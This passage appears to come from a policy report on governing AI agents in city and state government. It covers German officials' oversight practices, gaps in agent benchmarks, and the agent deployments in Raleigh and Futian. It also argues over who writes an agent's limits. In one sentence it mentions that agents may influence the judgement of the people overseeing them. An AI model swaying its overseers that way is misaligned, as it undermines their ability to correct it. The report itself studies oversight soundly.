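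A check at the time of purchase also misses later changes. Zenith's platform gained much of its autonomy from an update, and NASCIO expects real tools to gain new powers gradually. A city could require a new test and signature whenever an update or permission lets an agent do more without approval.

### What German officials said about oversight

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, examined whether public bodies are ready to oversee agents. They identified five oversight tasks from a literature review: coordinating the departments involved, testing agents before use, keeping them secure, seeing what they do, and auditing them independently. They also interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency.

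The officials described oversight designed for occasional approvals. It was generally well established only where the law required it, and only one official's organisation had an AI-specific body with formal authority. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and their heads could often veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as the kind of data a project used, but continuous oversight after approval was rare. Several officials described the relationship with these units as adversarial, and some had reduced the scope of projects before asking for approval. Projects went better when compliance staff were part of the project team.

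Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents make three existing problems worse. Agents do too much for staff to refer each event to a separate compliance unit, so oversight has to be continuous. The people who monitor them need to understand both the software and the work it does. Agents also act across departments, and officials already struggle to establish who is responsible for cross-department projects.

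One recommendation is that the departments using agents do much of the daily oversight while a central team coordinates it. Monitoring tools should separate technical checks from checks on the work itself, and the people who do the work should help design the screens they use. A road engineer, for example, needs to see that an agent has postponed 14 jobs in the southern district, not how many software calls failed. The tools must also allow for old computer systems and paper processes that leave gaps in the logs.

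The study interviewed only six officials, all of whom had attended a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. The interviews covered existing oversight of digital projects, not long experience with agents, so the conclusions about agents are partly predictions. The officials also said that employees outside digital units were already very busy and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. Giving those employees more to monitor could easily lead them to rush reviews and miss errors. Schmitz and colleagues would keep some central oversight because agents may also influence the judgement of the people overseeing them.

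### Testing an agent before adoption

Agencies often judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) that a benchmark is useful to a public agency if it tests whole processes, uses realistic tasks, covers public-sector work, and reports both cost and fairness. They used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all these criteria. Of the papers they analysed, 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

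In the sample they checked by hand, the researchers classified 24% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the language model classified 15% that way. The model may have missed some relevant benchmarks, but this hardly weakens the main result, since so few papers reported both cost and fairness.

Testing the whole process matters because errors accumulate. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent gets each step of a repair right 97% of the time. But if a repair takes six steps and errors are independent, the agent will complete only about 83% of repairs without an error (0.97⁶).

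A transport department could apply the same criteria by running last year's repair requests through the agent without sending any crews. It could then compare the agent with the engineers on their choices, the expected wait in each district and the cost per repair. According to the typology by Rystrøm and colleagues, New York launched its MyCity chatbot without enough testing on local rules, and the chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. A city lawyer might well have found the problem by asking the chatbot a few dozen questions before launch.

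A test on old records cannot show how an agent's own actions would change the data it later uses. Zenith's platform might have passed such a test, because the extra police patrols had not yet produced extra recorded incidents. A city would also need a small live trial, perhaps in one district and with the pause rule in force. It cannot rely much on other organisations' experience. A brief from George Mason University (2026) warned that governments and companies were adopting agents with almost no verified evidence about what works.

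### Agents in Raleigh and Futian

Raleigh, North Carolina, tested an agent named Alli from February to April 2026 and began using it in May, according to *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services* (Andrews, 2026). Alli handles common IT requests from city employees from start to finish and passes the rest to staff. A second agent, Ral-E, answers employees' questions and routes their requests. The city says its agents resolve nearly half of IT support requests without a person, and it wants to reach 85%. Fortune (2026) reported a 98% "deflection rate" for employee requests, but that term usually covers all requests that never reach staff, which can include those from people who gave up.

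ServiceNow, which supplies the agents, says that its AI specialists leave a full audit trail. Mark Wittenburg, the city's chief information officer, speaks for the project, but Andrews's article does not name anyone who is responsible for Alli's mistakes. This will matter more if the city carries out its plans to offer the agents to residents and use AI in permitting than it does now, when an employee who has forgotten a password can call the IT department. Wittenburg advises other cities to treat agents like employees in training. This is a sensible way to build trust slowly, but a manager can ask an employee to justify a refused permit and can discipline them for it. Raleigh should make someone responsible for Alli before it handles permits.

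In 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen in China, introduced 70 AI "employees", each with a human "guardian" who is held accountable if something goes wrong, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. A district official said at the time that the systems could not make decisions independently, Human Resources Online reported.

In March 2026 the district launched a new version, and announcements listed "autonomous decision-making" among its abilities. In the clearest example, however, an agent only makes recommendations to staff. When a business applies to change its hygiene licence, the agent downloads and checks seven documents, then recommends a conclusion. This takes minutes, while a manual check could take up to a working day, according to Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*. The agent also produces an audit report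 and notes for human review. Rules from September 2024 still require each department to assign an employee to oversee the system's safe use, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026).

Futian's guardians answer for a whole agent instead of each output, which is probably the only form of named sign-off that can keep up with an agent's work. But the new agents change as they store experience from use, so by summer a guardian may be answering for behaviour that nobody had seen in March. Guardians need regular tests of the current version, time to read the results, and the power to stop the agent. Without these, they will become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

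### Who writes the limits

Setting limits in advance gives even more discretion to the people who write them. In the road-repair example, whoever chose the 20% rule decided how much longer one district may wait than the city average. An engineer who would once have first fixed the pothole outside a dialysis clinic may now find it far down the agent's list. Officials can also use the limits as an excuse, saying that the agent stayed within the rules even if nobody had thought about the clinic.

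The objection is correct that written limits concentrate discretion, but the engineer loses most of their discretion anyway once the city hands the work to an agent. Without written limits, decisions then depend on the supplier's default settings and the agent's own adjustments, which residents can hardly challenge. With a short list of written limits, residents can read and dispute them before the city signs a contract, and the council can more easily find out who approved each one and question them.

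As with the weights in a planning model, the council need only approve the limits that determine which residents wait or pay more, and can leave the rest to engineers. But some technical limits have political effects. If streets in the poorer district are older and mostly need repairs costing more than €5,000, those repairs will wait for an engineer's approval while the agent immediately orders cheaper ones elsewhere. The council should therefore see how every limit, including those it leaves to engineers, is likely to affect each district.

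The city could also let engineers keep some discretion by reserving, say, €1 million of the €10 million road budget for repairs that the agent ranked too low. The engineers would explain each choice in a sentence. If many of these explanations mentioned clinics, the council would know it needed to change the agent's objectives.
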